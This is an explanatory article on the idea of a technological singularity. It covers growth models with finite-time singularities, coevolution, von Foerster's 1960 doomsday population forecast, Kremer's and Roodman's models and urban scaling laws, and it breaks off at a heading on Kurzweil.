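# The technological singularity and evolution in co-evolving systems

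## What "singularity" means, and evolution in surroundings that also evolve

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technical change accelerates out of control, breaks with the past or becomes unpredictable. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea before his death in 1957. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for it in the 1960s, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised it in a 1993 essay. Most versions now centre on artificial intelligence (AI), and several heads of technology companies claimed in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Other versions concern population, wealth and scientific knowledge, and a few writers treat the entire history of life as a single acceleration leading up to the singularity.

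Whatever grows changes its surroundings, and the changed surroundings may then speed it up or hold it back. Bacteria evolve among viruses that infect them, firms compete under laws that change, and a new machine is worth little until its users have learned to run it. The singularity is usually pictured as a single curve that bends upwards. Whether "singularity" is a coherent idea, and whether it is useful for forecasting, depends a good deal on what happens to that curve when everything around the growing thing is developing too.

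### Four senses of one word

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature and complained that writers, including Vinge, conflate them. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, also reports that the term is used inconsistently, and adds that people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) have largely stopped using it. Four of the nine meanings matter most.

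In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at zero. In some growth equations, the quantity passes every finite number before a particular date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Hardly anyone expects one in the real world, so proving that infinite growth is impossible refutes almost no one. Sandberg wrote that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is not sure that anybody working on the subject believes in it.

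The historical sense comes from a single sentence. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and no mechanism, and he does not mention thinking machines. The sentence directly follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so it is rather unclear what sort of ending the two men had in mind.

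*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Machines, or people assisted by machines, would become more intelligent than any human being and take over the work of progress. Nobody can predict what a mind far better than their own would do, so forecasting stops there. Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this limit, as an opaque wall across the future. Von Neumann seemed to him to mean ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would only get a glut of inventions that it never properly absorbed. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

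In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, Good (1966) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion. He also wanted it to happen, and opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

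None of these four ideas implies the others. Sandberg describes a model by the physicist Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand set a price step by step. For some supply and demand curves, the price moves chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting figures grows exponentially and soon makes the forecast worthless. Prediction has a limit in that market even though it contains no intelligent machine and no runaway growth. Savings at a fixed rate of interest accelerate forever in absolute terms, yet anyone can predict them and no date on the curve is special.

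### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, identifies a common idea after organising conference sessions on the subject and a volume of essays in which critics answered each contribution. According to Eden, every careful account of a singularity arriving by the middle of the century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The acceleration may be in intelligence itself, computation per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy. Superintelligence means minds so far above ours that an IQ score would no longer describe them. Eden explains discontinuity more through astronomy than mathematics, comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing.

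This summary is helpful but loose. It depends heavily on the word "careful", because Eden sets other accounts aside as implausible, incoherent or not singular, so the finding is partly true by definition. His discontinuity may also last anywhere from a few hours to decades, and a change that takes decades can be enormous yet predictable from the earlier trend. It seems better to reserve "discontinuity" for a change that nobody could have predicted from that trend, and to treat a steep continuation separately, however dramatic.

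The components also don't always appear together, and any of them can be missing. Eden reports the work of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures the rate at which energy flows through a given mass of galaxy, organism or machine, and finds one accelerating series from the early universe to modern technology. Chaisson accepts that something beyond human intelligence may come next, but sees no reason to think that step "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems". His account therefore includes acceleration and superintelligence but no break. Superintelligence is the missing component in von Neumann's view, which, on Vinge's reading of Ulam, included both acceleration and a break.

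Sandberg shows that a singularity doesn't even require acceleration, the component that looks hardest to do without. Suppose human ability is constant and machine ability rises in a straight line from a very low start. People are poor at telling weak machines apart but very good at noticing differences in human intelligence, so for a long time they see no progress. Then machine ability passes through the narrow human range in a few years and keeps rising, which shocks observers. Sandberg calls this a linear singularity and bases it on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Anyone who had plotted machine ability would have forecast the crossing correctly, so the shock comes from how observers perceive progress rather than from the trend.

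Evidence for one component therefore cannot replace evidence for another. Decades of ever faster computers show acceleration in computing, but inferring a break in history from them requires much more argument.

### An equation for growth that feeds on itself

Let x be the size of something that grows, such as a population or a stock of inventions. A simple family of growth laws is

dx/dt = k·x^p

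where dx/dt is the rate at which x increases, k sets the pace, and p is the feedback exponent: it fixes how strongly present size drives further growth. Economists use the form often, as Ord notes, because one number covers so many cases. With p = 0 growth is linear. With p = 1 the increase is proportional to size, which is exponential growth. Above 1, doubling x more than doubles the increase, so the percentage growth rate itself rises with size. This is hyperbolic growth.

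Take k = 0.01 a year and x = 1 at the start. Growth then begins at 1% a year whatever p is, and the exponent alone makes the difference afterwards. To find how long x takes to reach some size X, add up the time needed for each small gain. For p above 1 the sum comes to

t = (1 − X^(1−p)) / (k·(p − 1))

As X increases without limit, X^(1−p) approaches zero and t approaches 1/(k·(p − 1)), which is a finite number of years. The limit is 100 years when p = 2 and 1,000 years when p = 1.1.

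| Feedback exponent p | First doubling takes | Size after 90 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 years | 2.1 | never |
| 1 | 69 years | 2.5 | never |
| 1.1 | 67 years | 2.6 | 1,000 years |
| 2 | 50 years | 10 | 100 years |

The quantity becomes infinite in a finite time because its doubling times shrink by a constant factor. With p = 2, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the next 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. With p = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so the quantity still becomes infinite, but later.

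The table also shows why forecasters can have trouble distinguishing exponential growth (p = 1) from growth that becomes infinite in finite time (p = 1.1). After a century the two curves reach 2.72 and 2.87, a gap that rough historical data would easily hide. After 500 years they are far apart, at 148 and 1,024, but good records are unlikely to cover that long a period.

Growth faster than exponential does not always reach an infinite value in finite time, either. When growth is proportional to x^p, it does so for every p above 1, but Ord points out that this is a peculiarity of that family. He applies the test just used, which is whether the total time needed for all the gains between here and infinity is finite. If growth is proportional to x times the logarithm of x, that total is infinite, so the curve has a finite value on every date even though it eventually overtakes every exponential.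 Ord thinks that such a law could arise if weak spillovers between researchers made each one's contribution rise with the logarithm of their number. He grants that the zone between exponential growth and a finite-time singularity is narrow in this kind of model.

#### What one saturating input does

The case p = 2 has a natural reading. Write k·x² as k·x·x. One x stands for the things that multiply, and the other for the help each of them gets from the size of the whole: more people to learn from, say, or more parts to combine. Now suppose that this help levels off, since nobody can learn from a billion people at once. The equation becomes

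dx/dt = k·x²/(1 + x/K)

where K is the size at which the levelling-off begins to bite. While x is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is hyperbolic as before. Once x is far above K, the bracket is close to x/K, one x cancels, and what remains is k·K·x. That is exponential growth at the rate k·K.

With k = 0.01 and x = 1 at the start, as before, and K = 10, the growth rate begins just under 1% a year and climbs towards a ceiling of 10%. In year 100, when the original equation gives infinity, this one gives 5.7, and nothing special happens. x reaches 10 in about year 113 and 1,000 in about year 169. If K is 100 instead, x is near 30 in year 100 and the growth rate is climbing towards 100% a year, so the original date of the infinity still falls near a period of steep growth. For any finite K, however large, x stays finite in every year.

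Real models contain terms like this. Sandberg reviews one by Rein Taagepera, who linked population, technology and resources. Taagepera multiplied the growth of technology by a power of P/(U + P), where P is population and U is a characteristic population size. The fraction rises with P when P is small and levels off at 1 when P is large. The equation above has the same form, with x in place of P and K in place of U. Taagepera's model avoids finite-time singularities, but he noted that it still passes through crises in which growth shifts from one mode to another, possibly within a very short time.

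A harder limit applies when x has a ceiling, as when there is only so much to discover. Growth then follows an S-shaped curve, nearly exponential at first and flat at the end. The growth of anything made of matter is certain to slow in the very long run. Sandberg argues that expansion at the speed of light gives access to a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually exceeds. This limit may not apply to knowledge and culture.

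Some economists have gone further and rejected any growth law that ever gives an infinite value. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper that requires that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never have started from zero at a finite date in the past. In the family x^p, only p = 1 meets both conditions, leaving only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a simple model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity gives infinite forces at zero distance, and physicists conclude that the theory stops applying there, not that it fails for planets. On this view, an infinity in a growth model is a sign of a coming regime change, in which one growth law replaces another because some cause in the system has changed. Ord adds that a hyperbola could fit for only a short time yet cover a very wide range of sizes.

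Sandberg seems right that an impossible ending does not make the middle of the curve wrong. But if the law fails before the infinity, the calculated date of the infinity need not be the date of any real event, as the case K = 10 shows. A forecaster needs to know the size at which some other factor takes over, and the early part of the curve contains very little information about that.

### Evolution outside biology

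So far the surroundings have been only a constant, K. To describe how they develop too, we need a theory that applies to more than one kind of thing, and evolutionary theory is the usual candidate.

The theory of evolution by natural selection has three requirements, none of which is specific to biology. The members of a population must differ from each other (variation). Some of the differences must affect which members, or which traits, spread (selection). And what spreads must stay recognisably the same from one round to the next (retention). *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, attributes these conditions to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Recipes also meet them, because cooks vary their dishes, diners prefer some versions, and other cooks copy what sells.

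Generalised Darwinism is the claim that this scheme explains change in technologies, firms and institutions as well as in species. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen defended it in a 2010 book. They argue that the details differ from field to field (a firm has no genes, but new employees learn its routines), while the logic of variation, selection and inheritance stays the same. Other economists borrow the scheme more cautiously. In *Coevolution in Economic Systems* (2021), Almudi and Fatas-Villafranca say they use the biological words only "in a vaguely analogous sense". They use "selection" to mean that one set of firms or institutions gives way to a later, similar set in which those with more competitive traits have larger shares. "Replication" means that habits, technologies and norms spread through learning and imitation, at rates that depend on what people believe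 will serve their goals.

The standard objection is that inventors guide variation. A mutation occurs without regard to what the organism needs, whereas an engineer who alters a bridge is trying to improve it. The difference is real, and Vinge based part of his case on it. He wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, with the world serving as its own simulator, while people run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such trials even faster to open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

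Defenders of generalised Darwinism can reply that the theory requires variation but not any particular source of it. Selection still acts on intentional designs, since many that somebody thought promising fail. This reply defends the scope of the theory, but it does not show that results about the *speed* of biological evolution carry over to technology, and speed is most of what matters for questions about runaway growth. Variation guided by foresight, however, is least reliable where the surroundings adapt. An engineer can test a design against gravity, which will be the same next year, but testing it against a competitor who will redesign his own product after seeing it is much harder.

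The three requirements also do not imply that evolution speeds up. A population can vary, undergo selection and retain what works for a million years while changing little. In Sandberg's summary, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil holds that evolutionary processes naturally accelerate because the methods produced at one stage are used to create the next. That may be true in some cases, but it is an additional premise about what evolution produces and needs evidence in each case.

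### Landscapes, coevolution and niches

Biologists often picture selection with a fitness landscape, a map from each possible design to its success in given surroundings. For example, suppose the birds on an island can eat either small soft seeds or large hard ones. Birds with slender or heavy beaks do well, while those in between handle both foods badly. A graph of success against beak size then has two hills with a valley between them. Selection pushes a population uphill from wherever it is. Birds on the lower hill may therefore stay there indefinitely, since each small step towards the higher one makes them worse off. An inventor, who can think several steps ahead, may be able to cross such a valley.

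The phrase "in given surroundings" rests on a large assumption, that the landscape stays fixed. In coevolution, two or more systems each change the selection that acts on the others, so each system's landscape shifts as the others adapt. The historian of industry Johann Peter Murmann studied a clear example, which Almudi and Fatas-Villafranca retell. Between the 1860s and 1918, German dye makers, their research laboratories, the science of organic chemistry and the German universities developed together. Firms did better if they could hire trained chemists, and university chemistry did better where firms wanted its graduates and results. As a result, Germany came to lead the world dye industry. Here the changes helped both parties. When each side's gain is the other's loss, both may adapt continually without either getting ahead, which biologists call Red Queen dynamics.

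Almudi and Fatas-Villafranca define coevolution more broadly, requiring only that two domains shape each other's innovation, replication *or* selection. They note that evolutionary models of an industry tend to end in monopoly when they hold the surroundings fixed, with the fittest firm taking the whole market. Real markets seldom end this way, and the two economists think coevolution explains why.

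Organisms also alter surroundings that do not themselves evolve, which is called niche construction. When beavers dam a stream, they create a pond, and selection then favours beavers that swim well and can build a lodge with an underwater entrance. The pond has no heredity and competes with nothing, but it changes which traits selection favours in both beavers and frogs.

#### How surroundings change the exponent

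All this connects with the growth equation in a simple way. Write

dx/dt = k·x·y

where y is the support that each unit of x gets from its surroundings. If y stays fixed, x grows exponentially. If y rises in proportion to x, the right-hand side is proportional to x², and the equation has a finite-time singularity. If y falls in inverse proportion to x, because rivals, parasites or shortages increase as x does, the two cancel and growth is merely linear. In general, when y varies as x^q, the feedback exponent is 1 + q. So the exponent is not a property of the growing thing alone. The same microbe or the same technology may have an exponent of 2 in one setting and 0 in another, and it can pass from the first to the second without any change in itself.

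There are arguments for both signs of q. Sandberg summarises the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who holds that innovations spread through a shared medium of institutions and indirect signals. A better medium carries solutions to more people, and some of those solutions improve the medium again, so y rises with x. A simulation by Almudi and Fatas-Villafranca supports the opposite sign. One group of firms makes machines and another buys them to produce consumer goods. The buyers' capacity to absorb what they are offered constrains the makers' capacity to innovate, and policies that favour innovation in only one group can block the other, slow productivity growth or stop the joint process. This result from a model economy shows only that such an outcome is possible, but Vinge's glut of inventions that nobody properly absorbs would look much like it.

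The speed of the response matters as much as its direction. Ord considers growth that depends at each moment on how large x was a fixed time earlier. Such growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can never reach infinity in finite time. During the first delay period, growth depends only on past values of x, which are finite, so x is still finite when the period ends. The same reasoning applies to every later period. For example, if universities always need five years to train a chemist, the dye industry cannot have a finite-time singularity. Delay also helps x grow in hostile surroundings, because x can multiply freely until its enemies catch up.

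### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to world population, bacteria in a flask and AI research.

*Does growth feed on itself more than proportionally?* In terms of the equation, is the feedback exponent above 1, so that the percentage growth rate rises with size? The answer can depend on the yardstick. Ord's example is computer chess, where ratings on the usual Elo scale have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is essentially a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs improved exponentially if one measures the odds that they beat a fixed opponent. (A true finite-time singularity would survive the change of scale, as the logarithm of an infinite number is infinite too.)

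Growth may draw a response from predators, competitors, customers, raw materials or governments, and that response may help or hinder it. Whether the response is fast enough to matter depends on the doubling time of whatever is growing. A law that takes four years to pass is a quick response to a population that doubles every 69 years, but far too slow for one that doubles every month.

One way to tell whether the result is a break or only a steep stretch is to extend the growth law from before the change and see whether it fits what followed. In the equation with K = 10, the growth rate rises about tenfold, but one law holds throughout, so there is no break. A person with records only from the early years could still be badly wrong about what was coming, because as long as x is small compared with K, the curve that goes to infinity and the curve that never does are almost the same.

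## World population, cities and the forecast for 13 November 2026

One forecast of a finite-time singularity, for world population, named an exact day, which has now passed. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population at dates between the time of Christ and 1958, and they found a simple curve that typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The curve goes to infinity late in 2026.

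Most animal populations level off as they become crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might escape this because they can communicate and form coalitions. A population in which everyone cooperates is like a single player in a game against nature, and the player gets better as the population grows. They therefore let the growth rate per head rise with the size of the population, and used the historical estimates to find out how steeply.

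### The formula and the actual numbers

Their result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is population and t is the year. Since 0.99 is almost 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles whenever that number halves. The feedback exponent comes out at 2.01, so this is almost exactly the case p = 2 of the growth equation. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling times that the formula implies: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

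The day of the month should be taken less seriously than the year. Von Foerster's group gave their date, 2026.87, an error of 5.5 years either way. The decimal does fall in mid-November, but von Foerster was also born on 13 November, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out that von Foerster's group did not expect an infinite number of people.

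For 1960, the formula starts with the 66.87 years between 1960 and 2026.87. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion. The table repeats this calculation for other years. Most of the actual figures are the round-number milestones in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the last is the United Nations estimate for 2024, which had changed little a year later.

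| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | about 1 |
| 1927 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For a generation after 1960, the formula's figures were, if anything, too low. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the formula came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. The list of replies that Umpleby keeps on his website includes a 1975 article in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms still found population ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. Others say the formula overtook the actual population a year earlier, but the difference matters little because the formula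 gives 5.6 billion for 1994, very close to the real number. After that, the formula rose much faster than population, and by 2025 its figure was too high by a factor of nearly twelve.

Yet the growth rate had peaked long before, at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula required only about 1.5% that year, so the population kept extending its lead over the curve until the mid-1970s, then lost that lead in about two decades. Someone who checked the formula against the actual population in 1990 would have found an error of about 5% and might well have trusted it, although growth had stopped accelerating 27 years earlier. Sources therefore disagree about when the forecast failed. The growth rate began to fall in the 1960s, but the population didn't fall below the curve until the 1990s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*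 (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s.

### Kremer's model: more people, more ideas

The 1960 article does not explain how cooperation increases the population. The economist Michael Kremer gave an explanation in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990*.

With a fixed amount of land, output is A·L^α, where L is the number of people, A is the level of technology, and α is less than 1 because each additional farmer on the same fields adds less than the one before. Output per head is A·L^(α−1), which falls as the population rises. Kremer then assumes, following the English economist Thomas Malthus, that the population grows when people have more than they need to survive, because more of their children live, and shrinks when they have less. Income per head therefore keeps returning to subsistence, and technology alone determines how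 many people the land can feed. L is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so if α is one half, doubling the level of technology quadruples the population.

The other assumption concerns ideas. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and once a plough or a crop rotation exists, any number of people can copy it without using it up. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and everybody benefits from all of them. Technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population:

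(dA/dt)/A = g·L

where g measures how inventive each person is. Since population follows technology, its growth rate must be proportional to population too:

(dL/dt)/L = g·L/(1 − α)

Multiplying both sides by L gives a right-hand side that contains L². This is a feedback exponent of 2, the same value the 1960 article found by fitting a curve. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) also derive the square from interactions between pairs of people. They add that a version of the model that advances in discrete steps never reaches infinity.

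Kremer tested the model in two ways. First, he showed that over most of history, the population growth rate had risen along with population. Second, he compared regions that were cut off from each other when the ice sheets melted at the end of the last ice age and the sea rose. Their populations developed separately for thousands of years. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by about 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. On the much smaller Flinders Island, between Tasmania and mainland Australia, the inhabitants had died out.

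The island comparison is clever, and it doesn't depend on guesses about how many people lived in 5000 BCE. But it has only five cases, and the regions differ in climate, soil and which plants and animals people could domesticate. The comparison makes the model believable, but it doesn't show that the exponent is 2 rather than 1.5.

### Richer families had fewer children

In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Until modern times, a society that could feed more children ended up with more adults. This last step failed as countries grew richer and parents began to have fewer children, starting around 1800 in France, in the 1870s in much of north-western Europe, and during the twentieth century nearly everywhere else. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

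The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that population had boomed because more children survived, not because families had more of them. Sanitation, better food and an understanding of germs reduced early deaths. That decline could not continue indefinitely, since a death rate cannot fall below zero, and parents tend to have fewer children when nearly all of them survive. City life also lowered birth rates, because children can help with the work on a farm but are mainly an expense in a city. Education and paid work for women, together with contraception, accounted for much of the remaining fall in births.

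Spears thinks the forecast rested on a misunderstanding and that nobody ever had a reason to expect such growth to continue. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who has written a book on how many people the Earth can support, is kinder. He told the magazine that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The two views are largely compatible. A demographer would see Kremer's loop as falling mortality, since new technology keeps alive people who would otherwise have died. But Spears is right that falling mortality can only raise growth so far, and anyone could have worked out that limit in 1960. The formula requires population to grow by more than 4% a year from about 2002 onwards. Even the fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century scarcely grew that fast through births, so the curve was bound to fail around the turn of the century, however many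 children families wanted. In fact, falling birth rates began to slow world growth about forty years earlier.

Kremer allowed for this in the fuller version of his model, where population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are rich. If population settles at a constant level, g·L is also constant, so technology, A, grows at a fixed percentage rate and its growth changes from hyperbolic to exponential. Extra output then makes each person richer instead of supporting more people.

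This is a regime change in the strict sense, and for the world as a whole it was quick relative to the population's doubling time. World population took 47 years to double from two to four billion, and its growth rate had started to fall before the doubling was complete.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, proposed a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate to about half. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. Governments had some part in this, at times by force. India ran sterilisation campaigns between 1975 and 1977, and China introduced its one-child policy in 1979. Spears believes that birth rates would probably have fallen without either. If so, the decline came mostly from the decisions of couples who had never heard of the forecast.

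A warning can help prevent what it describes. Researchers discussed that possibility in Vienna on the forecast date, at a conference about end-of-the-world predictions organised by Yakovenko. *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives better examples than population, such as the ozone layer, where alarm led to international action that worked. The population growth rate peaked within three years of the forecast's publication, too soon for the forecast to have had much effect.

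### How far the date moves

Von Foerster and his colleagues were proud of how stable their date was. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the uncertainty was about ten years. They described the calculations as simple and did not print them.

Later work gives reason to doubt this. If population grows hyperbolically, a plot of 1 divided by population should be a straight line that slopes down to zero, reaching it in the year of the singularity. Yakovenko plotted modern population reconstructions from 10,000 BCE to 2023 this way. He found a straight line from about 1800 to 2000, pointing to 2030, but a much flatter one before about 1700. The curve he fitted to the earlier period goes to infinity in 3130, so a forecast based on these data in the time of Elizabeth I, who died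 in 1603, would have been eleven centuries too late.

For 1700, the 1960 formula gives 580 million people, which agrees very closely with Yakovenko's data. For the year 1, it gives 95 million, about half the 190 million on his fitted curve. The feedback exponent is close to 2 both before and after 1700, but the constant k becomes about four times larger after 1700, so the same number of people produces about four times as much growth. Yakovenko attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He supports this with a linear relation between population and the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000, but that relation doesn't establish that fossil fuels drove population growth, because a larger population would burn more fuel anyway. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* also finds that the doomsday curve works best for the industrial period,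 roughly the 290 years that ended in the 1960s.

So the two-thousand-year hyperbola is probably two or more shorter curves, though early population figures are too rough to settle the question. Even good recent data don't determine the singularity date precisely. Yakovenko describes a study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population figures up to 2000 using singularity years of 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three fit tolerably, because a small change in the power (from 0.88 to 1.01 to 1.14) compensated for each ten-year shift.

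After 2000 the points for 1/N bend away from the line, and Yakovenko fits the bend with a formula physicists use for two curves that approach each other without crossing. The formula replaces the singularity with a forecast peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline that mirrors the earlier rise. It fits the data well up to 2023, but the symmetry comes from the choice of function, which does not include ages, births or deaths. Popular Science already puts world population at around 8.3 billion, above the forecast peak, though Yakovenko uses a World Bank series that runs slightly lower than the UN's. The UN, which accounts for births and deaths by age, projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

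### Roodman's model of world output

If prosperity no longer leads to population growth, the old feedback might still operate through total output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* reports that world output from the year 1 to 1973 followed a steeper curve than population, in inverse proportion to the square of the remaining time. When the remaining time halves, output quadruples and its yearly increase grows eightfold. Since 8 is 4 to the power 1.5, the feedback exponent is 1.5, which is lower than that of population but still well above 1.

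In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, using estimates that begin in 10,000 BCE. Earlier writers had mostly drawn one smooth curve through such figures. Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes the starting point for all later growth. The fitted model produces a range of possible histories, which can be used to judge how unusual the actual one was. It also produces a range of dates at which modelled output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047.

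He thought people should take this result seriously, though not as a prediction that output will be infinite in 2047. If the long-run pattern resumes, he thought, some kind of economic explosion is likely, probably through artificial intelligence, since machines that did research would again allow output to buy more inventors. He also concluded more generally that the human trajectory is unstable. When he added natural resources that an economy can use up, the same kind of model could produce a collapse as well as a boom.

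The date itself carries little information. An exponent above 1 requires growth to speed up as the economy gets larger, but world output grew at roughly 5% a year in the 1960s and has mostly grown at closer to 3% since the 1970s. Over a series as long as Roodman's, fifty slow years can be explained as bad luck. Kremer's loop offers a more specific explanation: population growth stopped rising with income. If that is right, the median date depends mainly on data from before that change.

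### Cities that must innovate ever faster

Cities offer a different kind of evidence, because thousands of them exist at once and one can compare large with small. In 2007 the physicist Luís Bettencourt and four colleagues, among them Geoffrey West, did so in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They fitted many urban quantities to the law

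Y = Y₀·N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is the quantity in question, Y₀ is a constant and β is the scaling exponent. For roads, cables and petrol stations β came out at around 0.8, so large cities need less of them per person. For wages, patents, total output and also serious crime, it was mostly between 1.1 and 1.3. With β = 1.15, a city twice the size produces 2.22 times as much, or 11% more per person. The usual explanation is that people in large cities meet more people.

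To turn this into a theory of growth, the authors supposed that a city spends what it produces on two things, maintaining the inhabitants it has and adding new ones. If upkeep costs R per person and each additional person costs E, then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

When β is below 1, upkeep eventually catches up with production and the city stops growing, much as an animal does. When β equals 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1 and production exceeds upkeep at the start, the gap between them keeps widening and the population becomes infinite in finite time.

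If upkeep is ignored, a city growing by 2% a year with β = 1.15 would reach infinite size in 1/(0.02 × 0.15), or 333 years. Bettencourt and his colleagues expected a city to run into shortages and crisis well before then, unless a major innovation changed the constants in the equation and started a new curve, which they called resetting the clock. The time to infinity on a new curve is proportional to the city's starting size raised to the power 1 − β, so if the constants stay similar, a cycle that begins at ten million people lasts about 71% as long as one that begins at one million. Each innovation must therefore come sooner after the one before. As evidence, they showed that New York City's growth rate rose and fell in successive waves over two centuries.

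With upkeep left out, the time remaining before the singularity depends only on β and the current growth rate, so an innovation can postpone it only if the city grows more slowly just after the innovation than just before. That would be an odd effect for steam power or electricity to have. The resets also don't remove the singularity. If the city grows tenfold in every cycle and each cycle is 71% as long as the one before, all the cycles together last only about 3.4 times as long as the first, so infinitely many innovations would have to arrive before a fixed date.

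A city also takes most of its new inhabitants from villages, other towns and other countries, and the equation assumes that this supply never runs short. New York City had 7.9 million inhabitants in 1950 and 8.8 million in 2020. Its suburbs grew much more over the same period, so whether New York stopped growing depends on whether they are counted as part of it.

Where a city's boundary is drawn also affects the exponent. If the boundary includes the office towers but leaves out the suburbs where many of the workers live, a large city will look richer per inhabitant than it is. In *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew the cities of England and Wales in thousands of different ways, varying how dense an area had to be to count as urban and how many of its people had to commute to the centre. Most urban quantities were proportional to population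 however the boundaries were drawn. When a quantity was not proportional, its exponent varied considerably with the boundaries. This is a more serious problem for the growth equation than for a description of cities, because the equation's behaviour depends on whether the exponent is above or below 1.

Bettencourt and José Lobo replied in 2016 with *Urban Scaling in Europe*. They argued that a city should be defined by how it functions, as a single labour market, and they used boundaries drawn this way for France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. The data for each country roughly agreed with the theory but covered too few large cities for a firm conclusion. The pooled data clearly showed exponents above 1 for economic output. This is a fair reply, since there is no reason to expect an arbitrary boundary to reveal an economic law, and some advantage to size seems likely.

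A comparison of different cities in one year, such as London and Leeds, does not show that a single city follows the law as it grows. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy checked this in 2018 using the hours that drivers lose in traffic jams in about a hundred American cities. Individual cities did not follow the line suggested by the comparison between cities, and cities that reached the same size by different paths had different delays. Bettencourt and several co-authors replied in 2020 that a city's history mixes the effect of its size with changes that affect every city in the country, such as a general rise in productivity, and that comparing cities in one year measures the effect of size more cleanly. They may well be right, but the finite-time singularity comes from an equation for how one city changes over time.

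## Lists of milestones in the history of life and technology

Several writers have extended the same kind of curve from people and cities, which can be counted, to the whole history of life, for which they have only events. They list milestones, from the first cells to the internet, and find that the gaps between them keep shrinking. On this view, biological evolution and technical progress form one accelerating series, and a singularity in this century would be its next or last milestone.

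### Kurzweil's law and his countdown chart

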